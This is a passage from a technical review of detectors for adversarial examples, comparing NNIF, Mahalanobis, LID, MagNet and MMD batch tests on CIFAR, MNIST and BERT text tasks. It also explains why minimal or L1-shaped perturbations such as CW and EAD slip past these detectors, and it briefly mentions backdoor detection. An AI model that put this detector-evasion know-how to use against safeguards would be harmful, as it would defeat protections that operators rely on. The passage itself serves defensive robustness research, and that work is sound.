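| LID | 90.12 | 94.67 | 95.43 | 97.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.80 | 98.95 | 96.49 | 96.96 |

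The ranks of harmful images are nearly useless for detection. Harmful images almost always come from a class other than the predicted one, so they are far down the list of neighbours whether or not the input is adversarial. The ranks of helpful images, the most direct test of NNIF's original idea, work very well against DeepFool but poorly against FGSM. Once the detector has the distances to the helpful images, adding their ranks makes almost no difference.

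The benefit of adding influence to plain proximity depends on the attack. Against DeepFool, distances to helpful images outperform every competing detector by more than three points. Against CW, these distances alone do no better than LID, and NNIF performs best only when it also uses distances to harmful images. Mahalanobis distance, which uses no influence scores, detects FGSM and JSMA best.

Even the DeepFool result doesn't isolate the effect of influence, because none of the rivals uses raw distances to individual training images. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors counts the neighbours' labels, LID uses ratios of distances, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the centre of a class. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also wasn't very local in these experiments, since its best setting for most attacks on CIFAR-10 was 4,900 neighbours, about the number of training images in each class.

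A fairer control would give the same logistic regression the distances to the nearest training images of the predicted class, with no influence scores. DeepFool leaves an image right at the decision boundary, where it is probably unusually far from almost every member of its new class. If so, a detector using these distances might work nearly as well as one using distances to helpful training images, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Cohen and colleagues did not run this comparison.

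### Training on one attack and facing another

All of these scores are for a defender who knows which attack is coming and can train on it. To test the detectors without that knowledge, Cohen and colleagues trained them on FGSM alone and tested them on the other five attacks. The results for CIFAR-10 depend heavily on which layers the detector uses.

| Attack | NNIF, embedding | NNIF, all layers | Mahalanobis, embedding | Mahalanobis, all layers |
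|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (used in training) | 87.75 | 99.96 | 96.80 | 99.80 |
| JSMA | 94.81 | 92.76 | 98.95 | 96.11 |
| DeepFool | 97.98 | 79.84 | 95.03 | 86.25 |
| CW | 98.98 | 84.44 | 89.57 | 85.17 |
| PGD | 93.94 | 81.66 | 91.39 | 84.24 |
| EAD | 86.95 | 70.02 | 68.87 | 68.30 |

When NNIF uses every layer, it detects FGSM almost perfectly, but its AUC against DeepFool is only 79.84%. Using only the embedding makes it much worse at detecting FGSM but raises its AUC against DeepFool to 97.98%, close to the 99.82% it gets when trained on DeepFool itself.

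The detector has overfitted to the attack rather than to particular images, since it still recognises FGSM on images it has never seen. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, which probably leaves a strong trace in the early layers. A logistic regression with access to those layers learns to rely on that trace, but DeepFool's much smaller perturbations hardly produce it. In the embedding, the detector can't use this trace and has to rely on the image's position relative to the training images that support its label, and every successful attack changes that label.

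An even clearer example is CIFAR-100, where NNIF trained on FGSM with only the embedding had an AUC of 78.82% against DeepFool, slightly better than the 77.17% it got when trained on DeepFool with every layer. But the extra layers sometimes help transfer. On the same dataset, they raised the AUC from 80.76% to 89.52% against JSMA and from 81.87% to 85.79% against PGD. A defender who doesn't know the attack would probably still do better with only the embedding, though they would lose the near-perfect FGSM scores.

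### Adversarial text

Tonni and Dras tested their text version of NNIF on two tasks, using the language model BERT as the classifier. In the IMDB task, BERT classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In MultiNLI, it classifies one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. One attack misspells words by swapping, dropping or adding letters or by imitating typing slips. The other replaces words with synonyms. Half of the detectors' inputs were benign, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows each detector's accuracy, which is not comparable with an AUC.

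| Task and attack | NNIF | Mahalanobis | LID | MDRE | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, misspellings | 100.0% | 91.7% | 81.4% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| IMDB, synonyms | 89.9% | 81.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| MultiNLI, misspellings | 74.5% | 69.7% | 70.4% | 68.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI, synonyms | 73.5% | 62.1% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 69.7% |

MDRE is the most informative comparison because it is close to the control missing from the image experiments. It uses four language models to measure how far a text is from the nearest training texts with the same predicted label. NNIF beat it by 6 to 20 points. Some of that lead may come from the number of features, since NNIF's logistic regression used 2,000 per text.

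The misspelling attack on film reviews could alter up to half the words in a text, which makes the perfect score against it less surprising. The changes were small only in that a reader could still follow the review. MultiNLI is harder for every detector. Its texts average 34 words, compared with 262 for IMDB, and its test sentences come from different sources than its training sentences.

The embedding alone was also less useful for detecting attacks on text than on images. Mahalanobis distance on this last hidden layer was only 53.6% accurate against synonym attacks on IMDB, and adding the other layers raised this to 81.5%. On CIFAR-10 images, the embedding was enough for an AUC above 96% against four of the six attacks. NNIF also needed more influential examples for text. Its accuracy kept rising as Tonni and Dras increased the number towards 500 helpful and 500 harmful examples, whereas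 30 to 50 of each worked best against every attack on CIFAR-100.

Tonni and Dras also tried to measure what influence contributes. For 1,000 pairs of original and attacked texts, they took the 100 most influential training texts for each version and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. They repeated this with the 100 nearest neighbours. On IMDB with the synonym attack, the average accuracy was 78% for influential texts and 56% for neighbours. On MultiNLI with the same attack, both were about 56%.

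This suggests that an attack usually changes which training texts are influential more than it changes which are nearby. But any successful attack would cause some of this difference, because changing the predicted label makes texts with a different label helpful. A detector is also never given both the original and attacked versions to compare, so a difference between the two groups doesn't directly show how well it can detect attacks.

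### Do the scores measure influence?

If NNIF's influence scores were mostly wrong, its good results would need another explanation. The obvious way to check influence estimates is to compare them with leave-one-out retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for the 40 training images that seemed most influential on a given test image, retraining from the trained weights for 6% of the original training steps. They used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the estimated and actual rankings agreed. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

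For a network with 2,600 parameters on MNIST, the correlation was 0.87. On CIFAR-10, using the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.42 for an 18-layer ResNet and 0.36 for a 50-layer one. With a test image of median loss, it fell to 0.26 and 0.09. NNIF's 34-layer network is between these two in depth, and most of its benign inputs would have low losses, so the median-loss figures are probably more relevant. Basu and colleagues also found poor correlations on CIFAR-100 and correlations below 0.15 on ImageNet.

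These figures measure the order among 40 images already at the top of the list. NNIF mainly needs the right images to be somewhere near the top, so the figures don't show that it picks the wrong ones. Retraining is also a noisy standard. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cites evidence that much of the apparent error comes from randomness in initialisation and training. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examines the validation procedures used in the earlier experiments.

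Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence estimates accurately answer a different question. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at the end of training, $f(\theta,x)$ the network's output and $z$ the example to remove. The estimates approximate the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

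The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions, measured by a divergence $D$. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, to simulate forgetting it, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. For a 20-layer ResNet on MNIST, the estimated changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.09 with the changes after retraining from scratch and 0.81 with the changes under this function.

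The answer to this question may be more useful to a detector than the effect of retraining from scratch. NNIF needs to know which training images support a prediction in the network that made it, and retraining produces a different network. But Bae and colleagues got these correlations with light damping and a solver that added little error, and the five updates in the NNIF code may not match those conditions.

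There is also reason to expect influence scores to change under attack. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) notes that the test image affects the formula only through its own gradient. A perturbation $\delta$ changes that gradient by about $\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$, and in a simple network the change grows with the number of input values. NNIF benefits from this sensitivity, but an informed attacker could also use it to choose which training images look helpful.

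### Better estimates and faster detectors

Several recent methods improve the influence estimates. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) reports that LiSSA, the iterative method from Koh and Liang's paper, tends to be inaccurate. The 2025 paper's method gets better estimates with less time and memory by choosing more carefully which training examples to use for the Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) finds that a poor approximation of the inverse-Hessian step can badly degrade the results.

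*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) addresses a different error. When a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, the standard formula tends to underestimate the effect of removing examples, even in logistic regression. The corrected version takes little more computation. For NNIF, the correction would matter only if the standard formula underestimated the effect of removing some images more than others.

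More accurate scores still may not identify the examples a person would expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on text that included sentences with a certain grammatical construction, or about a certain fact, and another on the same text without them. They did this to confirm that the sentences had taught the model something, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many lacked the construction or fact. They left out methods that retrace the training process, which could match retraining more closely, because those methods scale poorly to many queries. That would also be a problem for a detector, which has a new query for every input.

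None of this has made NNIF practical, because better solvers don't reduce its main cost, the gradients of thousands of training images.

Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025) present a more promising approach that avoids both steps in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They make many slightly altered copies of the trained network and record each copy's loss on every example. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, the examples depend on the same parameters. To a first approximation, the covariance of the losses equals the damped influence function up to a sign. The method works on networks with billions of parameters.

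Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turned this into a detector. They compare each input with a small set of trusted benign images that the network did not train on. If $\ell_x$ is the list of losses on input $x$ across the altered networks, computed with its predicted label, and $T_c$ is the set of trusted images in class $c$, one version of their score is

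$$S(x)=\max_c\;\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{z\in T_c}\mathrm{Corr}(\ell_z,\ell_x)$$

A low score means no class of trusted images accounts for the prediction. The detector needs neither the original training set nor any adversarial examples. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 altered networks and about 15 milliseconds with 250, though these times come from processing 12,000 images together.

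Keenan and colleagues designed the detector mainly for backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a network during training. Their evidence on adversarial examples is preliminary. In a two-dimensional map of the correlations for one CIFAR-10 network, images attacked with PGD formed their own clusters within each class, but they report no AUC for detecting these images.

They do report AUCs for unfamiliar images that nobody has attacked, and on these influence has no consistent advantage over proximity. When the unfamiliar images resembled CIFAR-10, plain nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of 90.6%, compared with 86.5% for the better of two influence scores. When they were very different from CIFAR-10, influence was slightly ahead, with 93.9% against 93.0%, but only in a version that needs all the test images at once.

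## Why do very small perturbations escape these detectors?

A detector flags an attacked image only if the attack pushes the image's score past the threshold. When the score is reconstruction error, a perturbation of a given length can change it only by a limited amount, and for the smallest attacks that amount is within the ordinary variation among benign images. Scores based on hidden layers have no useful limit of this kind, but they struggle with minimal attacks because these leave the image close to a decision boundary, where benign images that are hard to classify also lie.

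### How far a perturbation can move the reconstruction error

Suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ never changes a detection score $s$ by more than $K$ times its own length:

$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

If the detector's score $s$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, a benign image $x$ that scores below the threshold $\tau$ stays below it after any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| < (\tau - s(x))/K$. This holds whatever the direction of $\delta$, and whether or not the attacker knows about the detector.

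For reconstruction error, $K$ follows from the triangle inequality, which implies that the lengths of two vectors differ by no more than the length of their difference. Applied to $x - ae(x)$ before and after the attack, it gives

$$|E(x+\delta)-E(x)| \;\le\; \|\delta - (ae(x+\delta)-ae(x))\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \|ae(x+\delta)-ae(x)\|$$

The last term is how far the rebuilt image moves. If the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely, the rebuilt image doesn't move and $K = 1$. If the rebuilt image can move by up to $L$ times the length of the perturbation, $K = 1 + L$.

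If an autoencoder rebuilds a CIFAR-10 image with an error of 0.02 in each of its 3,072 numbers, the image's L2 error score is $0.02\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.11. Carlini and Wagner (2017) report in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier produces perturbations with an average length of 0.30. If the autoencoder removes a perturbation of that length, the score can rise to 1.41 at most.

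The actual rise is usually much smaller. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so by the Pythagorean theorem the score rises from 1.11 to $\sqrt{1.11^2 + 0.30^2}$, or about 1.15. This rise of 0.04 is close to $\|\delta\|^2/(2E)$, so halving the perturbation cuts the rise to about a quarter. An FGSM perturbation that moves every number by 0.05 has a length of 2.77 and raises the score to about 2.98.

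Whether a rise of 0.04 is noticeable depends on how much the error varies among benign images. For example, an aeroplane against a clear sky is easier to reconstruct than a frog among leaves. If benign errors are normally distributed with a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a threshold of 1.69 flags 1% of benign images.

| Perturbation | Length | Typical score | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
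|---|---|---|---|
| Average CW attack | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.3% |
| Every number moves by 4/255 | 0.87 | 1.41 | 9% |
| Every number moves by 8/255 | 1.74 | 2.06 | 100% |
| FGSM, every number moves by 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.98 | 100% |

The detector is almost useless against the first attack and perfect against the last two. Lowering the threshold would catch more CW images, but it would also flag too many benign ones. Catching half of the CW images would require a threshold of about 1.15, which flags more than 40% of benign images, and catching 90% would mean flagging 86% of benign images. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed spread. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.06, the detector would catch just 4% of the CW images at a 1% false positive rate.

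Meng and Chen want MagNet's threshold to be low enough to catch slight perturbations but not so low that it flags benign images. They also point out that training a detector on adversarial examples doesn't remove this trade-off. An earlier detector produced many false positives when trained on slightly perturbed images, and it missed slight perturbations when trained on heavily perturbed ones.

### Detection rates at different sizes

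Recent measurements show a similar decline at small sizes. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests a strong detector called EPS-AD on unfamiliar attacks from other networks. The detector's average AUC is 94% with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, but notably lower with 4/255, which is partly why the paper uses 4/255 for its own attack. Even that budget is not especially small, since changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 produces a perturbation nearly three times as long as the average CW perturbation in the example.

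People also have difficulty detecting very small perturbations. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which participants did poorly on the smallest perturbations but spotted most of those at 4/255 or above, and over 80% at 8/255. A human reviewer would therefore help least with the small perturbations that automatic detectors are also worst at catching.

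MNIST made early detectors look better than they were because fooling a network on it takes unusually large perturbations. In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 perturbation of 2.05 to fool an undefended network on MNIST, but only 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Benign MNIST images also vary far less than CIFAR-10 images, especially in their black borders, which makes perturbations easier to detect.

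One of the ten detectors used principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from most variation to least. The last 74 of MNIST's 784 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance and lie mostly in the blank border around the digits. Adversarial digits stood out clearly in these components. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the same test found no difference between adversarial and benign images.

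### Why hidden layers escape the bound

The inequality also applies to distances in the embedding, but $K$ then has to account for how much the network could amplify the perturbation. If each of 34 layers could at most double the distance between two inputs, $K$ could be as large as $2^{34}$, about 17 billion. A bound that loose doesn't guarantee that any perturbation will escape detection. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls numerical bounds of this kind "vacuous" for standard networks.

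The real amplification is smaller but still considerable, and it is uneven. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured it in *A Few Large Shifts* by comparing original images with altered versions. They divided the average squared change in each layer's activations by the change at the previous layer, and used harmless alterations to find the normal range of this ratio for each layer.

Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, about 88% of attacked images exceeded the normal range at one or more steps, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of an attack's total amplification.

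This explains how a detector that reads hidden layers can catch an attack that barely changes the pixels. But these measurements compare each image with its original, which a detector never has. An attack may move the activations far from those of the original and still leave them within the range typical of clean images.

### Just past the decision boundary

An attack that minimises its perturbation stops soon after the label changes, so it leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a detection method. Let $f_k$ be the classifier's output for the correct class and $f_t$ its output for the wrong one. Before the attack, $f_t - f_k$ is negative. If a perturbation can move the whole vector of outputs by at most $L\|\delta\|$, it can raise the difference between two of them by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. After a successful attack, the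 wrong class therefore leads by no more than

$$f_t(x+\delta) - f_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$$

A detector that flags every input whose top class leads by less than $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ catches every successful attack of length $\varepsilon$ or less. The smallest attacks are the hardest to detect by their distance from benign data, but they must also have the smallest leads.

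This approach also produces false positives. Nobody can compute a useful $L$ for an ordinary network, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to an L2 length of 0.5, their detectors rejected every successful attack they tested, but one of them also rejected 93.6% of benign images. Retraining the classifier on adversarial examples moved benign images further from the boundary and reduced that rate to 32.2%, but it requires changing the classifier, which the detectors otherwise avoid.

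The ImageNet results look far better, with every attack rejected and a false positive rate of 3.6% for one vision transformer. However, the limit was an L2 length of 0.1, and attacks only slightly larger would fall outside the guarantee. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, an evenly spread perturbation of that length would change each color value by about a fifteenth of one 8-bit step.

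### Kernel density on CIFAR-10

Kernel density should be low for an image that lies between two classes. Carlini and Wagner tested this with their own attack, which searches for the closest adversarial example to each test image. The density detector worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, so by this measure most of them looked more normal than the originals. A different threshold can't fix that, and flagging high densities instead would probably fail too, because typical benign images also have high densities.

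Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, since most of their CIFAR-10 images had lower density when the iterative attack stopped at the boundary. The networks and attacks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that being close to a boundary doesn't determine whether the density is high or low. Carlini and Wagner attribute the success on MNIST to the detector behaving like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

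Other detectors in the same study also did much worse against the CW attack than against cruder ones. A network that read an early hidden layer caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of CW images, while flagging 28% of benign ones. Another detector, based on the principal components of hidden activations, caught 56% with a false positive rate of 40% in its first stage.

Feinman and colleagues' other score, however, caught 95% of the CW images on CIFAR-10. It measures how much the output varies when random units are switched off, and this variation tends to be larger near a boundary. A minimal attack can therefore leave clear evidence in the network even when the density score does not detect it.

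### Small in pixels or barely across the boundary

NNIF's results against DeepFool also suggest that small perturbations are not always hard to detect. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that will flip the label, yet NNIF detects it almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, NNIF does poorly against the same attack.

The number of classes is a more likely explanation for the difference than pixel size, since the perturbations are small on both datasets. With 100 classes, many benign images lie near class boundaries, as slightly perturbed adversarial images do. On CIFAR-10, most benign images are probably well inside their own class's cluster, so an image that has only just crossed a boundary is in a sparsely populated region.

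Cohen and colleagues also discarded the benign images that the classifier got wrong (8% of the test images on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100), which removed many of the ambiguous ones. If NNIF did no better than chance at telling the discarded images from DeepFool images, including them would lower its embedding-only AUC from 99.8% to about 96% on CIFAR-10, and from 84% to about 73% on CIFAR-100. A user might not mind these false positives, since each would stop a wrong prediction, but the detector would then be finding likely errors as much as attacks.

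A perturbation that barely changes the pixels can still move an image far past the decision boundary. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, CW attacks with the confidence set to 20 had an average L2 length of only 0.126, and a lead of 20 in the logits would make the wrong label almost certain. FGSM can change every pixel by its full budget and still move the image only just across the boundary. A detector that measures closeness to the boundary may therefore miss the CW image and catch the FGSM one. Reconstruction error would also be better at catching FGSM than CW, because FGSM's perturbation is larger.

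Yun and colleagues built a detector with one score for each kind of evidence. Recovery Testing trains small networks on benign images to reconstruct earlier layers' activations from the last embedding. It gives a high score when the reconstruction is poor, especially if the error is concentrated in a few layers. Logit-layer Testing alters the input slightly and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers. It gives more weight to inputs with uncertain predictions, which tend to be near a decision boundary.

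Yun and colleagues put both scores on a common scale, based on their values for benign images, and add the squares of the scaled scores. An extreme value of either score can then be enough to flag an input, which should help a defender who doesn't know how far past the boundary an attack will go.

### MagNet's dip at medium confidence

MagNet also combines two methods, but one of them, the reformer, repairs images instead of flagging them. Meng and Chen tested how the two work together on CIFAR-10 by raising the confidence of the CW attack from 0 to 100, which usually enlarges the perturbation.

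The reformer restored most of the correct labels at low confidence, while high-confidence images were far enough from the manifold for the detectors to reject them. At intermediate confidence, MagNet's accuracy dipped because the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet effective. Meng and Chen call this a "window of opportunity" for the attacker, though accuracy stayed above 80% throughout their tests.

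Suppose the reformer can repair perturbations up to some length $a$, and the detector catches those longer than $b$. Perturbations get past both defenses only if $a$ is less than $b$ and their length falls between the two. The values of $a$ and $b$ vary between real images, so the accuracy dips instead of falling to zero. A stricter detector would narrow the gap by lowering $b$, but would also produce more false positives.

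On MNIST, Meng and Chen saw no dip, and accuracy was above 99% at every confidence they tried. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) did find a dip on MNIST, at confidences between 10 and 20. They had trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the published results, so the overlap may depend on how well MagNet is trained.

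### The shape of the perturbation

Lu and colleagues' main finding was that an attacker who knows nothing about MagNet can often beat it by using a different norm. They attacked the undefended classifier with EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to CW, and then passed the images to MagNet. About 90% of EAD's images got through on MNIST, compared with 10% of CW's. On CIFAR-10, the figures were about 80% and 52%. These are the best results over a range of confidence settings, and an attacker unaware of MagNet could not know which setting was best.

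The CIFAR-10 results show how much the shape of a perturbation matters. If $n$ numbers all change by the same amount, $n$ equals $(L_1/L_2)^2$, so the two average norms give a rough picture of a typical perturbation. (The same calculation is impossible for seven of the eight EAD results on MNIST, because their published L1 lengths are smaller than their L2 lengths, which no perturbation allows.)

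| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Got past MagNet | L1 | L2 | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 52.0% | 3.68 | 0.126 | 850 numbers changing by 0.004 |
| EAD, weak L1 penalty | 69.2% | 3.02 | 0.242 | 156 numbers changing by 0.02 |
| EAD, weak L1 penalty, smallest L1 result kept | 60.5% | 1.17 | 0.327 | 13 numbers changing by 0.09 |
| EAD, strong L1 penalty, smallest L1 result kept | 79.8% | 2.88 | 0.805 | 13 numbers changing by 0.22 |

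The most successful attack has an L2 length more than six times that of CW but a smaller L1 length, and MagNet's reconstruction detector for CIFAR-10 uses the L1 norm. With a benign error of 0.02 per number, as in the earlier example, an image's L1 error would be about 61. If the autoencoder removed a perturbation with an L1 length of 2.88, that error could rise by no more than 5%. This detector would therefore be unlikely to catch any of these attacks, including CW.

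EAD therefore probably does better than CW because its perturbations are more likely to survive the reformer. Meng and Chen trained their CIFAR-10 autoencoder to remove random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. The autoencoder may smooth away a change of 0.004 in 850 places, which is well within that noise, but it may reproduce a change of 0.22 in 13 places, which is very different from the noise it was trained to remove.

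The bottom two rows of the table fit this explanation. Both attacks change about 13 numbers, but the one that makes larger changes succeeds more often. In this range, a larger perturbation is harder for the reformer to correct but still too small for the detectors to flag.

Lu and colleagues tried to strengthen MagNet by giving its autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3. This helped against CW, but EAD's best success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.8% to 93.7%, perhaps because a larger autoencoder copies isolated details more faithfully. On MNIST, adding the divergence detectors that MagNet normally uses only for CIFAR-10 cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%, but also reduced accuracy on benign digits from 99.1% to 97.8%.

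Two attacks that use the same norm can differ in how easy they are to detect, because their perturbations have different shapes. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes a detector that measures an image's gradient energy, roughly how sharply its intensities vary from one pixel to the next. PGD adds less gradient energy than FGSM and also fools the classifier more often. An L-infinity budget alone is therefore a poor predictor of how easy an attack will be to detect.

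### Adversarial examples on the manifold

So far, the difficulty has been measuring small distances when the benign data is itself noisy. A detector that could measure distance to the manifold exactly would not have this problem, as long as adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They made a dataset called FONTS by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them at random. Because a known formula generates every image, the dataset's manifold is known. They attacked a classifier with PGD, stopping when the label changed, and then searched for the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example.

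The closest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image. The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so the distance to the manifold was almost exactly the length of the perturbation. The same pattern appeared on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, with a cruder estimate of the manifold based on each image's 50 nearest neighbours. This supports the basic assumption behind distance detectors, but it also means that a small perturbation produces only a small distance, even when measured exactly. To detect that distance, a detector must estimate the manifold with an even smaller error.

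Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They changed the code from which a generator produces an image, rather than the image's pixels, until the classifier misclassified the image. On FONTS, the changes were slight rotations and similar transformations. On EMNIST, they included removing the tail of a handwritten 8. To keep the true label the same, they used a separate generator for each class.

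No measure of distance to the manifold can reveal a misclassified image that lies on the manifold, because its distance is zero. Stutz and colleagues argue that these images are ordinary classification errors that an attacker has deliberately found. As they gave the classifier more training data, its test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while attacks in pixel space remained about as successful. Meng and Chen's definition would not count an on-manifold image as adversarial, since the process that generates natural images could have produced it, but this doesn't help a user whose classifier has mislabelled the image.

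On-manifold adversarial examples were harder to find than ordinary ones and usually required larger changes to the pixels. In other settings, they can be very close to the original inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack that moved points only along the sphere's surface found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere.

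A nearest-neighbour distance wouldn't help here either. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so a benign point is much further from its neighbours than the attack has to move it. All points on the sphere, including the misclassified ones, are also equally likely under the data distribution.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors must be this close for any classifier that is not perfect. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

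$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors formed a single cap around one pole, a cap covering 1% of the surface would extend almost to the equator, and so would be close to almost everything else.

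The nearest errors lie in different places for the spheres and the letters, and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) suggests why. It emphasises codimension, the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the manifold. The sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction leads off it and hundreds run along it. A FONTS image has 784 pixels but only a few ways to vary, so hundreds of directions lead off the manifold, and the training data do not constrain the classifier along them. If photographs also lie near a low-dimensional manifold, most small attacks on them should leave it, as distance detectors assume.

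## Can a batch of inputs be tested when a single input cannot?

Averaging over many images shrinks the ordinary variation that hides a small perturbation in a single image, but preserves the effect of the attack. A batch test therefore uses a two-sample test, which compares a set of new inputs with a reference set of benign ones to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

Suppose again that an attack shifts some measurement by a fifth of its standard deviation. The detector averages the measurement over a batch and sets its threshold so that it flags 5% of benign batches. If the measurement follows a bell curve and every input in the batch is adversarial, detection improves with batch size as follows:

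| Inputs in the batch | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked batches flagged | 7% | 16% | 41% | 64% | 88% | 99.8% |

This calculation assumes the defender knows which measurement the attack shifts and in which direction. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets without this information.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

MMD needs a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$, as in kernel density. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the benign distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the distribution behind the new batch, then

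$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

When the two distributions are the same, inputs are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, any difference between the distributions makes MMD positive. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest gap between a function's average on one set and its average on the other, over all functions in a certain class.

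In practice, one estimates each term by averaging over pairs of inputs, and chance alone will move the MMD estimate away from zero. To measure how far, a permutation test pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the inputs at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD for each split. If the batch is benign, the original MMD should be typical of the recomputed values.

For example, suppose each input is a single number and the bandwidth is 1. The benign values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the batch is 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two different values from the same set have an average similarity of 0.350, and two from different sets 0.057, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.350 + 0.350 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.586. There are 70 ways to divide the eight values into two groups of four. Assigning the values alternately gives −0.40, since the estimate can be negative even though the true MMD² can't. Only the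 original division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.586, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, and a test at the 5% level flags the batch. With three values in each group there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could never fall below 10%.

For larger sets, the test tries $R$ random divisions and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : \mathrm{MMD}^2_{(r)} \ge \mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{observed}}\}}{R+1}$$

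If the inputs are independent, a test at the 5% level flags at most 5% of benign batches, whichever kernel it uses. A poorly chosen kernel makes the test miss adversarial batches.

### Two results from 2017

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test to raw inputs with a Gaussian kernel. They reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This argument doesn't account for the classifier's ordinary mistakes or establish how many inputs a test would need to detect the difference.

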